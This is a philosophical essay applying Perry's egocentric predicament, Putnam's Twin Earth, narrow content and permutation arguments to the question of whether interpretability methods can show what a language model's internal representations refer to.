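# The egocentric predicament in interpretability: can a model's internal representations show what they refer to?

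## Perry's egocentric predicament and the same question asked of a model

The egocentric predicament is that nobody can examine a thing without standing in a knowing relation to it. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry (1876–1957) introduced the term in his article *The Ego-centric Predicament* (1910). Many philosophers of the time held that reality depends on mind, and they supported this view by arguing that nobody can produce an example of a thing that no mind is aware of. Perry agreed that this is impossible but denied that anything about reality follows from it.

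A related question has come up about artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. These networks compute very long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, often report that some of these numbers represent something, such as the city of Paris, a position on a game board, or the falsehood of a sentence. Anyone with access to the network can read the numbers exactly. It is much less clear that reading them can establish that they stand for Paris, without further facts about Paris or about how the network came to be connected with it. Perry's argument is a good place to start because it concerns which conclusions can be drawn from a restricted point of view.

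### The argument of 1910

Idealism, the doctrine that reality is in some way mental, dominated American philosophy in the second half of the nineteenth century. Its most influential American defender was Josiah Royce, one of Perry's teachers at Harvard, who held that to be is to embody the meaning of a system of ideas. According to Neuber (2022), in *Perry, the ‘Ego-Centric Predicament’, and the Rise of Analytic Philosophy*, Perry thought that polemics against other people's inexact wording convince nobody, so he began his attack on idealism by writing out for himself the proposition he meant to examine.

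Perry's notation has three terms. T is a thing, such as a tulip. E is an ego, or knower. RC is the conscious relation E has to T when E sees, remembers or thinks of the tulip. The expression (E) RC (T) stands for the whole complex, which is this person's awareness of this tulip. Ontological idealism is the proposition that "(E) RC (T) defines T". This is a much stronger claim than that people know about tulips. It means that what the tulip is depends on its place in the complex, so there would be no T without E and RC.

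The natural way to test the claim is to compare a tulip that somebody is aware of with one that nobody is aware of, and see what difference the awareness makes. Perry went through the ways of attempting this. An investigator can look for tulips that nobody is aware of, but she becomes aware of any she finds. She can watch a tulip before and after someone else notices it, but she is aware of it the whole time. She can try to subtract the awareness in thought and consider what remains, but considering it is also a way of being aware of it. Or she can actually end her awareness by closing her eyes and thinking of nothing, but then she cannot tell what happened to the tulip.

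Perry stated the difficulty in terms of two methods of inquiry from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). The method of agreement compares several cases in which an effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they share. Mill's example is soap. If combining an oil with an alkali produces a soapy substance under conditions that otherwise have nothing in common, the combination is the cause. The method of difference compares a case where the effect occurs with a case where it does not, when the two differ in only one circumstance. If circumstances A, B and C together produce effects a, b and c, while B and C alone produce only b and c, then A is responsible for a. Mill rated this method well above the method of agreement, which can pick out a circumstance that always accompanies the effect but has no part in causing it, as day always precedes night.

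The idealist has an endless supply of cases for the method of agreement, since every tulip, star or number that anybody has examined was an object of somebody's awareness. The method of difference has no cases, because a negative instance would have to be something the investigator examines without standing in any relation to it. The agreement is also not evidence for idealism, because the procedure for collecting cases ensures that they will all agree whether or not tulips depend on minds. Perry compared this reasoning to that of a man who speaks only English, notices that everybody he understands speaks English, and concludes that no other language is intelligible.

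*The New Realism* (1912), which Perry wrote with five other philosophers, distinguishes two propositions that the predicament encourages people to confuse, that all known things are known and that all things are known. If K(x) means "somebody knows x", the first proposition is "for every x, if K(x), then K(x)", which is true whatever K means and is therefore uninformative. The second is "for every x, K(x)". Idealism needs the second, which does not follow from the first, however many instances of the first one collects. The argument looks persuasive because a reader accepts the first proposition and then mistakes it for the second. Neuber quotes Bertrand Russell, who was in close agreement with the group, as saying that the same reasoning would prove that Russell must be acquainted with everybody named Smith.

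Perry distinguished idealists who think the mind creates its objects (Berkeley), idealists who think it gives them their form (Kant), and idealists who identify the thing with the thing as known (Royce). He argued that Royce's subtler version rests on a plain logical error. T does stand in the relation RC to E whenever E knows it. But replacing "T" with "(E) RC (T)" wherever it appears identifies a complex with one of its own parts, and it assumes an answer to the disputed question of what the relation does to T. Perry illustrated this with a citizen who becomes President. The citizen and the President are the same person, but nobody infers that one must be President to be a citizen.

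### What Perry did not conclude

Perry was a realist, and he raised the egocentric predicament to take an argument away from the idealists. According to *The New Realism*, which he co-wrote, the predicament amounts to "a difficulty of procedure, rather than to a character of things". Hardly any of the common summary of the predicament is Perry's. In that summary, all knowledge consists of mental representations, nobody can get outside their own representations to compare them with the world, and so reality is out of reach and perhaps does not exist. Perry and his co-authors rejected the premise about representations. They held that a world that exists independently of anybody's knowledge can be present to consciousness directly, with no copy or idea in between. They were trying to replace the theory of Descartes and Locke, in which the mind has direct access only to its own ideas.

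Perry's contemporaries argued that the predicament raised problems for realism too. According to Neuber, John Dewey objected that if everything anyone can discuss stands in the knowing relation, realists and idealists have only words left to disagree about. James Bissett Pratt called the predicament a boomerang because it also puts the realists' independent things beyond their grasp. Arthur Lovejoy, whose objection was the most careful, agreed that the predicament does not show that realism is false, but said it makes realism problematic because no realist can ever exhibit a thing outside the cognitive relation.

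Perry replied that realists do not argue from the predicament, and that its only use is to block other people's arguments. That answers Dewey and Pratt. It does not fully answer Lovejoy, but it didn't need to, since an argument that proves nothing leaves realism still unproved. Perry built his positive case on analysis. Where comparing instances fails, one can still analyse the complex into its parts and work out what an ego is, what a thing is, and what it is for one to know the other. He argued that a thing can stand in a relation without depending on it, so the presence of the knowing relation in every case of knowledge is no evidence of dependence.

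The difference between Perry's version of the predicament and the popular one matters a good deal for machines. On Perry's version, if a method cannot reveal a connection between a network's internal states and Paris, that is a fact about the method, and the connection may or may not exist. It is therefore a bad inference to conclude, as in the popular version, that a network with only its own internal states to go on is cut off from the world, and that it is a mistake to say those states refer to Paris.

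### Networks, and what their states are supposed to stand for

A language model is a neural network that works on text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists. The simplest kind of layer computes h = f(Wx + b). It multiplies the incoming numbers x by a table of numbers W, adds the numbers b, and applies a fixed function f to the result. The numbers in W and b are the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The numbers in h are the activations, which change with the input.

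Training on text consists mostly of predicting the next token. The network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After repeating this over an enormous body of writing, the network can continue "The Louvre is a museum in" with "Paris". Developers usually train chatbots further after this stage, and many current models also take in images and sound, but in the basic case the only input is text.

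A layer's n activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point h in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a list v of n numbers, and the quantity a = v · h (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far the point lies along that direction. Suppose researchers find a direction for which a is large when the input concerns the Louvre, the Seine or the Paris Commune, and close to zero when it concerns tax law or frogs. They claim that the direction represents Paris.

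Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that "representation" in machine learning usually means only an internal encoding of data that the model can use for some operation. In that sense, the claim that a model represents something is modest and quite possibly true. Philosophers of mind also require that a state representing Paris be about Paris, and they don't think correlation with something is enough for that.

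Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for interpretability researchers, explains the distinction with a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the invented example, the vehicle is the activation along the direction v. It helps to divide what is represented further, into the referent and the content. The referent is the thing in the world, in this case Paris. The content is what the vehicle represents that thing as being. "The capital of France" and "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" have the same referent but different contents, and a person could understand both without knowing that they refer to the same place.

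Much writing on interpretability uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. The same essay collects examples from two influential papers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote of features connected by weights, which puts features inside the network, and also of neurons that recognise dog-related features, which puts them in the picture of the dog. Elhage and colleagues alternated between the same two uses in 2022. Writers can easily avoid the ambiguity by keeping "feature" for what is inside the network and using "input property" for what the feature responds to. Otherwise, a reader who meets "the Paris feature" can infer from the existence of a direction that it is about a city, without noticing the inference. Perry objected to a rather similar mistake, in which the thing as known was substituted for the thing itself.

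With vehicle and content distinguished, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, can ask separately which parts of a network act as vehicles and what their contents are. They also ask whether language models represent real-world entities or only the grammatical and statistical properties of words, a question that bears directly on the Paris direction. The direction might stand for the city, or for the word "Paris" and the words that tend to appear near it. The observations so far, high values for some texts and low values for others, fit both descriptions.

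The theory that a state represents whatever reliably sets it off has trouble accounting for error, a standard difficulty that Landau and Keren take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a sentence about the old silk workshops of Lyon also strongly activates the Paris direction, and the network goes on to write about the Seine. We want to say that the network has misrepresented Lyon as Paris. But if the state represents whatever sets it off, it represents Paris-or-Lyon, and the sentence about Lyon fits that description, so there has been no error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory on which states can never be wrong fails to explain representation, because a representation can be false of its object.

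Fodor's other point was that causes come in chains. Reflected light and the image on the retina lie between a dog and the brain state it triggers, and the causal story alone does not establish that the brain state represents the dog rather than another link. For a text-trained network the chain is much longer. It runs from the city to the people who lived in it or read about it, to what they wrote, to the files a company collected, to the tokens, and finally to the activations. Landau and Keren conclude that correlation alone does not fix content, and I think the Paris case supports this, because the activation correlates with every link in that chain.

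### The model's position and the interpreter's

Perry never wrote about machines, and he asked whether things depend on being known, which is a different question from what a state refers to. His reasoning about comparisons still applies to models if we distinguish two positions that are easy to confuse.

Let w be the state of the world, and let o be the observation function, the process that turns states of the world into input data. For a language model, o covers everything that happens between events and the text the model receives. The input is x = o(w), and with the weights held fixed, the activations are some function F of that input. The activations therefore equal F(o(w)), so the world can affect them only through x. If the Louvre burned down this morning and a user types the same question about its opening hours that she typed yesterday, the activations will be the same as yesterday's.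 A web search would give the network more text and a camera would give it pixels, but these are also inputs. Two states of the world that produce identical inputs still produce identical activations, so the network cannot check its inputs against the world except through more inputs.

A model has its own version of Perry's predicament, and of the two inferences he separated. Whatever affects the model's computation does so through the input, which is true but almost trivial. It does not follow that the computation is only about inputs. A person who has only read about Paris also depends on what reaches her eyes, but few people would say that her thoughts are only about the text she read.

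The interpreter can read the model's weights and activations, and she can also visit Paris. Perry ruled out several comparisons, including observing a thing before and after another knower becomes aware of it. He needed a thing outside every knowing relation, and in this comparison the investigator is aware of the thing throughout. The interpreter needs only a case in which Paris exists without being related to this particular model, and such cases are easy to find. At some expense, she could train a second network on the same text with every mention of Paris removed, and she could still visit the city. She is aware of Paris in both cases, so her awareness cannot explain a difference between the two networks.

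Perry's own view of minds fits this, though he did not apply it to networks. *Present Philosophical Tendencies* (1912, reprinted 1929) argues that a mind is as open to general observation as the motions of the stars. Its owner has a convenient record of what has passed through it but no special authority about its nature. For example, Perry had seen the King of Saxony in 1903 and could recall the event at will, but an observant bystander would have known of it too. If that is right about people, there is even less reason to let a model's reports about its own states decide what those states refer to.

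With access to both sides, the interpreter can use the method of difference. She can keep the weights fixed, change one word of the input from "Paris" to "Lyon", and see whether the activation along the direction falls. She can also keep the input fixed and change the activation itself. Williams and colleagues describe it as common practice for researchers to remove or alter an internal component and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. If lowering the activation makes the network stop naming the Seine, the direction plays some part in producing that answer. Finally, she can leave the network and the input alone while the city changes, as in the case of the fire. The activations don't change, but she can find out that an answer that used to be true is now false.

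Mill thought the method of difference was best suited to artificial experiment, because it requires two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one, and nature seldom supplies them. He gave the human mind as an example of a subject where experimenters could hardly hope to meet this requirement, since too many unknown circumstances surround each case. Interpretability researchers can come far closer with a network, because they can run it twice on the same sentence and change a single number in the second run.

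She can also fail to use this advantage. If she collects the hundred passages that activate the direction most strongly and finds that all of them mention Paris, she has used the method of agreement. But the same passages may all mention France or museums, or come from travel guides. Unlike Perry's investigator, she can check negative cases, such as a travel guide to Lyon, and her conclusion is weak only because she did not.

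Even a well-designed comparison may vary the wrong thing. When she swaps "Paris" for "Lyon", she changes the text but not the city, and if the city changed while the text stayed the same, the activations would not change. If she replaces "Paris" with "the French capital" and the activation stays high, she has good evidence that the direction responds to more than a single string, but it is still responding to a class of texts. She connects those texts to the city through her own knowledge of what they are about, and she has not yet shown that the model's state is also about the city. Another network might have the same weights and activations but have learned from writings about a different city, on another planet, whose inhabitants also called it Paris.

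## Why identical internal states can refer to different things

Two networks with the same weights and activations, one trained on writings about Paris and the other on writings about another planet's Paris, are the central case in an argument with three premises:

1. Pure inspection of a network yields only its weights, its activations and its responses to inputs.
2. Two networks can agree in all of these and differ in what their states refer to.
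3. What is the same in both networks cannot fix what differs between them.

Therefore, inspection alone does not fix the referent.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If inspection could determine what a network's states refer to, there would be a rule that takes a complete record of the network's internals and returns the referent of any given state. A rule gives the same answer for the same record, so if two networks had identical records, their corresponding states would have to refer to the same things. This contradicts the second premise. Most of the dispute is about whether two networks can have identical records but different referents.

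### Twin Earth

In a 1975 thought experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a copy of Earth where another liquid, XYZ, takes the place of H2O. XYZ falls as rain, fills the lakes and has every property of water that people had noticed by 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the liquid's chemical structure. Oscar, a man on Earth, and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, both use the word "water". Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H2O and Twin Oscar's refers to XYZ, because Twin Oscar has never seen H2O, talked about it or come into contact with it. The two men are the same inside, so the difference in what they refer to must come from outside them.

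Oscar's word "water" referred to H2O even though he had never heard of H2O. Putnam's explanation was that speakers in 1750 used "water" for a natural kind, a kind whose members share an underlying nature that explains how they look and behave. They did not need to know what that nature was. If some of the liquid on Earth had turned out to be XYZ, "water" would have referred to both liquids. If the liquid had turned out to have a huge number of different structures, the word would probably have referred to anything that looked like water. The speakers' intentions are the same in all these cases, and the chemistry of their surroundings determines what the word applies to.

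Externalism is the view that what a state refers to depends partly on facts outside the system that has it. Tyler Burge argued that these facts include how other people talk. In his best-known example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If the people around him had used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments in general, he could have been in exactly the same internal state but had a different belief, which might have been true. Language models get their words from people's writing, so dependence on how people talk may matter for them at least as much as dependence on chemistry.

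Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, applies the Twin Earth thought experiment to a thinker that can understand and produce language but has no sight, hearing or touch. He leaves open whether any language model is such a thinker. He imagines two physically identical thinkers of this kind, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, that take in and produce sentences about "water". Chalmers concludes that the first refers to H2O and the second to XYZ, because each thinker's community of speakers connects it to the local liquid. He sees no clear reason why what language models refer to couldn't depend on their surroundings in the same way, if they refer to anything at all.

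Putnam's version is flawed because human bodies consist mostly of water, so Twin Oscar cannot be an exact duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other examples, such as one that switches elms and beeches, avoid this problem. Networks avoid it too, because weights are numbers and two computers can hold exactly the same ones. Suppose a company on each planet collects a library of books written before 1750, and the two libraries are identical letter for letter. Training computes a network's weights from the texts and some settings, including the starting values for any random choices, so networks trained on the two libraries with the same settings would have the same weights. The example would fail with modern libraries, because their chemistry books would give different formulas for water. An example with names is easier to construct. The two planets' writings about Paris could match in every detail,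 including the street plan, and still describe two different cities.

### The argument as a diagram

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, propose a definition that makes it easier to see which parts of this story are inside the network. They begin with a world W and the observation function, which they write as α, from W to inputs X. The network turns inputs into outputs Y in two steps. The first, f1, takes X to the activations Z at some chosen point inside the network, and the second, f2, takes Z to Y. A readout g then takes Z to a simpler space M. M is a world model if there is a function φ from W to M such that

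φ = g ∘ f1 ∘ α,

where the small circle means "applied after". Someone who starts from a state of the world must arrive at the same point of M whether she applies φ directly or goes through the data, the network and the readout. Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately.

Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to predict very accurately whether a review was favourable.

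| Symbol | General meaning | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the reviewers, their emotions and their surroundings |
| α | observation function | the writing and collecting of reviews |
| X | inputs | the text of the reviews |
| f1 | the first part of the computation | the network's intermediate calculations |
| Z | activations | the values of all its neurons |
| g | readout | taking the value of one neuron |
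| M | the model | the writer's sentiment |
| φ | map from the world to the model | a human labeller's judgement of the sentiment |

The definition would be empty if g could be any function, since one could then define φ as g ∘ f1 ∘ α. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ to belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The class for g is often the linear functions. When W is the real world, they may have to settle for a φ that a person can understand, which in practice often means the judgements of human labellers.

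Li and colleagues did not apply the definition to Twin Earth, and the following derivation is an extension of their diagram, not a result of theirs. Let W₁ be the possible states of Earth and W₂ those of Twin Earth, with observation functions α₁ and α₂ that both produce text. Suppose a state w₁ of Earth and a state w₂ of Twin Earth yield the same input:

α₁(w₁) = α₂(w₂) = x.

With the same weights, identical inputs give identical activations, so the readout gives the same point m = g(f1(x)) for both networks. But there are now two functions from a world to M:

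φ₁ = g ∘ f1 ∘ α₁, which is defined on states of Earth, and
φ₂ = g ∘ f1 ∘ α₂, which is defined on states of Twin Earth.

φ₁(w₁) and φ₂(w₂) both equal m, but φ₁ and φ₂ are different functions because they have different domains. An interpreter who has only f1, f2, g, Z and M cannot tell whether she is dealing with φ₁ or φ₂. If she writes down φ₁, she has brought in W₁ and α₁ from her own knowledge of where the text came from.

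Li and colleagues' further conditions do not help her with this. They call a world model "learned" if no comparably simple function could read M straight off the inputs, "emergent" if none could read it off the outputs, and "causal" if M predicts some varying aspect of the output. In the review network, fixing the neuron at zero produced negative text and fixing it at one produced positive text, so that world model is causal. These conditions are good tests of whether a network does some computation and uses the result. But they depend only on X, Z, M and Y, which are the same in the twin networks, so a model that passes on Earth also passes on Twin Earth.

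The derivation shows that the networks' internal states do not distinguish the two worlds, but it does not establish that the networks refer to different things. One could put both planets into a single W, with a single φ, and hold that the state stands for H2O-or-XYZ in both networks, much as the Paris direction might stand for Paris-or-Lyon. The diagram permits this because W can be any object on which one can define a function. Ruling it out requires Putnam's judgement that Oscar's word was never about a liquid on a planet he had no contact with.

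### Objections to the premises

The premise about what inspection yields is true only if inspection excludes where the training texts came from. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) lists the computational facts about a network as its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history. "History" could mean only the sequence of texts the network received in training, which the twin networks share, or it could also include where the texts came from, which is a fact about the world. In practice, interpreters seldom exclude such facts. A researcher who notices that a direction responds to the word "Louvre" already knows what the Louvre is and that it is on Earth.

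Another objection is that weights and activations leave out something that belongs to the network. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers discusses Justin Fisher's example of two species. One evolved under cosmic rays that arrive in pulses every hundredth of a second, and its members' brains need the pulses to function. The other evolved without the rays, and its members' brains function only in their absence. Members of the two species could momentarily have physically identical brains while one was driving and the other was playing the saxophone. Chalmers concedes that a physical snapshot does not settle what either is thinking, so he counts two beings as duplicates only if they are also disposed to go from one internal state to the next in the same way. Networks have a milder form of this problem, because a file of weights computes nothing until software runs it, and different software might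 compute something else from the same weights. The premise therefore includes responses to inputs as well as weights and activations, so the twin networks are duplicates by the stricter standard too.

The premise that identical networks can differ in their referents has drawn more opposition. Some philosophers deny that Putnam's example shows any difference in what Oscar and his twin are thinking. Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned with concepts of witches and phlogiston, which do not exist, so the environment cannot have supplied the content of those concepts. Because these concepts guide reasoning and action just as the concept of water does, Segal infers that the content that explains reasoning is internal even for concepts of things that exist. This is plausible as a claim about explaining behaviour but less convincing as a claim about referents, because whether "there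 is water in this beaker" is true depends on what is in the beaker and on what "water" applies to.

Some everyday cases do not depend on any view about natural kinds. Suppose two strangers open new conversations with the same chatbot and both type "My dog has stopped eating." If the model's random choices also match, the activations and replies are identical, but "your dog" refers to a beagle in one conversation and a terrier in the other. The philosophers Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have a similar example with people. Two duplicates sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250", but one of them is in room 251. Cases like these show that identical activations can refer to different things. They are weaker evidence about a standing direction such as the one for Paris, whose supposed referent stays the same across conversations, so the argument about such directions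 has to rely on the twin cities.

A more radical objection is that neither network refers to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a version of this, using a condition from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, that someone who picks up a name from another speaker must intend to use it for whatever that speaker used it for. If models have no such intentions, then training on human text does not let them borrow referents, and the twin networks do not differ in reference because neither refers to anything. This would make the second premise false of language models, but inspection still could not establish that a direction refers to Paris. And if one network did have the intention, its twin would have it too. The intention may be necessary for reference, but it does not select the referent by itself, because each network would intend to follow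 the speakers it learned from, and those speakers live on different planets.

A model's internal organisation still matters. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that externalist accounts of language models do not explain what internal organisation lets an inherited referent guide a model's behaviour. Inheriting the word is not enough to explain this, since a parrot that had learned to say "Paris" would also have got the word from people who were talking about the city.

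### What narrow content would tell an interpreter

Chalmers wants to read a network's beliefs, goals and similar states from its computations, and he counts externalism among the objections to doing so. He has three replies. The interpreter's data could include facts about the environment, although it is not obvious in advance how to specify them, and some may be unknown. The interpreter could instead settle for narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. Or she could mix the two, using facts about the environment when she has them and relatively narrow descriptions when she does not. For example, she might report that a network has a belief about "the clear liquid around here" rather than about water. Chalmers thinks this loses little of the explanation.

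Philosophers disagree about what narrow content is. On one proposal, it is a description that Oscar and his twin share, such as "the colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here". But words like "liquid" and "lake" may also depend on the environment. The difficulty is worse for Paris, since the obvious description is "the city on the Seine that contains the Louvre", and "Seine" and "Louvre" refer to different things on Twin Earth. On another proposal, narrow content is a state's role in reasoning. If a thinker puts a symbol between P and Q when she believes both, and will infer either one from the result, the symbol plausibly means "and". It is harder to see how a role in reasoning could be the meaning of "Paris".

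Jerry Fodor and Stephen White proposed that narrow content is a function from environments to ordinary contents. If N is the narrow content of Oscar's "water" state, then N(Earth) = H2O and N(Twin Earth) = XYZ. Because the twins share N but refer to different things, N determines a referent only together with an environment. The relevant environment includes the one in which the thinker acquired the concept. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth tomorrow, his "water" thoughts would still be about H2O, and he would probably mistake XYZ for it. By the same reasoning, copying a trained network to a computer on Twin Earth would not immediately change its referents, so an interpreter would need to know where the training text came from as well as where the network was running.

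An interpreter with a full account of narrow content could predict a good deal, including what the network infers from what and that it will recommend "water" to a thirsty user on either planet. She would also know things that a list of referents leaves out. In an example of Kripke's, a Frenchman called Pierre believes that "Londres" is pretty and, after moving to England, that "London" is not, without realising that they are the same city. His beliefs contradict each other if one looks only at the referent, but he has made no error of logic. Similarly, Chalmers mentions research on editing facts in which a language model seemed to treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, although both words refer to cheese.

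A researcher could not tell from narrow content alone whether a model's conclusion is true. If Lake Superior were full of XYZ, the thought "Lake Superior is full of water" would be true for Twin Oscar and false for Oscar, even though its narrow content is the same for both. This seriously limits the use of a model's internal states to check its answers.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne doubt that narrow content is useful. They argue that it should at least determine whether a thought is true once the circumstances in which it occurs are added, and they try to show that no reasonable list of circumstances is enough for this. The example of the two office workers shows that specifying the world is not enough, because one must also specify who is thinking. In another example, Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical brain and thinks "Kit is human" once in each half. One thought is about a person on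 his left and the other is about a wax figure on his right, so only one is true, although the thinker, the time and the world are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics reply that the two halves are really two thinkers, and others that content belongs to a thinker's whole state and not to single thoughts. The case is more realistic for networks than for people, because one copy of a set of weights can process many conversations in parallel, and two of them might be the conversations about the dogs. The weights don't determine whether that counts as one system or two.

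### "Zero" and networks that do arithmetic

Twin Earth cases are much harder to construct for some words than for others. Chalmers calls a use of a word deferential if its referent depends on how other people use the word, as it does for Burge's arthritis patient. He calls a word Twin-Earthable if two duplicates could use it to refer to different things without either of them deferring to anyone. "Water" is Twin-Earthable, but "zero" apparently is not. Two duplicates might refer to different things by "zero" if each deferred to a community with its own usage. But if both rely on their own understanding, and count and subtract alike, it is hard to see what in their surroundings could make the word refer to different numbers, since zero has no hidden makeup as water does. Chalmers thinks "two", "and", "cause" and "friend" are not Twin-Earthable either, at least in their core uses.

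Putnam's and Burge's arguments therefore support only what Chalmers calls weak externalism, the claim that some thoughts depend on relations to the environment, and not strong externalism, the claim that all thoughts do. Chalmers sees nothing in these arguments that would prevent a thinker with no senses from judging that one plus one is two or proving that there are infinitely many primes.

The argument against pure inspection should likewise be limited to states that stand for particular things or natural kinds, and states whose referents depend on other people's usage. These still include much of what interpretability researchers report. In 2024, for example, researchers labelled some units in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet as the Golden Gate Bridge, Rwanda and Rosalind Franklin, and it is easy to imagine a twin for each.

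Networks that do arithmetic may be an exception. Li and colleagues use the example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12. Here the world W can be the set of pairs of numbers, and one can write down every function in the diagram exactly. They think one may even be able to find a model M that completely determines the output. If a state can refer to the number five just by having the right role in addition, an interpreter who found that state could identify its referent without knowing which planet the network came from.

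It is uncertain whether a part of a network that does arithmetic refers to five and no other number. Permutation arguments cast doubt on this by reassigning what the network's states stand for while preserving the relations among those things. It is also unclear whether the states represent numbers at all. A network that adds 9 and 5 to get 2 could be adding numbers modulo 12, or it could be working out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Its weights might be the same in both cases, even though hours are events in the world and numbers are not. A chatbot that has read the word "zero" millions of times may also use it deferentially, so that what it refers to depends on how other people use the word. The more reliably the chatbot does arithmetic itself, the stronger the case that what it refers to does not depend on anyone else.

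### Fixing a referent and giving evidence of one

The argument concerns what fixes a referent, meaning what makes a state refer to one thing and not another. This is different from evidence about what the state refers to. A photograph of one of two identical twins does not show which twin it is of, because that depends on who stood in front of the camera. But if one twin was abroad that day, the photograph is excellent evidence that the other was in the room, and it also shows what she was wearing.

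Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes the difference exact. Let D be everything that inspection reveals, and let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses about what a direction refers to. Then

odds of H₁ against H₂ after inspection = odds before × P(D given H₁) / P(D given H₂).

If H₁ is Paris and H₂ is the Paris of Twin Earth, the network would look the same either way, so the fraction is 1 and inspection does not change the odds. However, the interpreter knows that the company collected its text on Earth, so the odds overwhelmingly favoured H₁ before she looked at any activations. If H₂ is Lyon instead, knowing where the text came from does not settle the question, because people on Earth write about both cities, but inspection can help. Suppose that strong activation on a passage about the Louvre is fifty times as probable if the direction refers to Paris as if it refers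 to Lyon. Strong activation on one such passage then multiplies the odds in favour of Paris by fifty, and further passages can raise them more, though by less if they resemble the first.

Internal states do not determine what they refer to, but they can be strong evidence of it once we know the world the model was trained in. The usual interpretability methods already assume something like this. Chalmers describes two principles behind them. The first is that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. The second is that a state represents what it leads the system to act on or talk about. Both rely on the interpreter's knowledge of, for example, which texts are about Paris.

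The strength of the evidence depends on whether the rival hypotheses would have left different traces in the text. An interpreter can test whether the direction refers to Paris, Texas, by giving the network passages about that town and checking whether the direction responds. This works because people have written different things about the town and the French city. Separating the French city from the word "Paris" is much harder, because most writing about the city contains the word. Finding that activations are arranged like a map of France is not enough either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models with different architectures can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

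## Whether internal structure singles out a referent

On a map of France, the mark for Paris stands for Paris partly because of where it lies among the other marks. Structuralists hope the same is true of a network's states. Suppose the states for thousands of cities, rivers and people are related to one another in a dense pattern, and only one part of the world has that pattern. The state in Paris's position would then refer to Paris. An interpreter could discover this from the pattern, without tracing each state back to its causes.

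The proposal relies on a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among other things. If d(a, b) is the distance between two states and D(x, y) the distance between two places, the mapping f is a structural correspondence when

D(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b) for every pair of states a and b.

Other relations can replace distance. A structuralist can admit that a Paris on another planet would fit the pattern equally well, but reply that no such planet exists. She only needs to claim that a rich enough pattern has a single match in the actual world.

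### Three states and three towns

A network might have three states, where a is 2 units from both b and c, and b is 1 unit from c. Three towns, A, B and C, lie at the same distances from each other. There are six ways to pair the states with the towns, and two of them preserve every distance. Both pair a with A, but b can go with either B or C, and c with the other. Because the pattern of distances is symmetrical, it cannot determine whether b stands for B or C.

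Now let the distances be 3 between a and b, 4 between a and c, and 5 between b and c, with towns to match. Exchanging B and C would turn the distances into 4, 3 and 5, which don't match, and the other four alternatives fail too, so exactly one pairing works. Real networks have far more states and more complicated patterns, so a structuralist can reasonably expect them to be more like this example.

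But the pairing is unique only among pairings with A, B and C, which somebody chose before the calculation began. Any other three towns at distances 3, 4 and 5 would fit equally well, as would three holes drilled in a board if the unit is a centimetre. A larger pattern helps to some extent, since few other sets of a thousand towns will have the same distances as a given thousand. But this assumes that the relevant relation in the world is distance between towns, and nothing in the network's geometry requires that.

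### Newman, Putnam and Lewis

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that a match in structure means little if any relation counts. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, which held that we can know the structure of the physical world but not the intrinsic character of what is in it. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has any structure one chooses. For example, three teacups can be given the structure of three towns by pairing each cup with a town and defining the "cup-distance" between two cups as the distance between their towns. In mathematics a relation is a list of which things go with which, so cup-distance qualifies. The statement "some relation among external things has this structure" therefore conveys only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

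Hilary Putnam, who invented Twin Earth, later argued that the trouble remains even if we fix the collection of things and also fix which sentences are true. Let p be a permutation, a reshuffling that sends each thing in the world to some thing and never sends two things to the same one. Reinterpret the language as follows:

- a name that referred to x now refers to p(x);
- a relation that held between x and y now holds between p(x) and p(y), and between no other pairs.

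Every sentence keeps its truth value. If p swaps Paris and Lyon and leaves everything else alone, then "Paris" refers to Lyon, "Lyon" refers to Paris, and "is north of" now holds between Lyon and Paris in that order. "Paris is north of Lyon" is therefore still true. A network that produced every truth about France and made every correct inference among them would fit both interpretations.

The obvious reply is that "Paris" refers to Paris because people's use of the word has the right causal connection to that city. Putnam answered that this only adds more sentences to the theory, and that "causal connection" can be reinterpreted along with everything else. His critics, including David Lewis, objected that the constraint is for the word to actually be causally connected to the city, whether or not anyone has a theory about that connection. This is a good answer to Putnam, but it doesn't help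 anyone who hoped to explain reference without appealing to causes.

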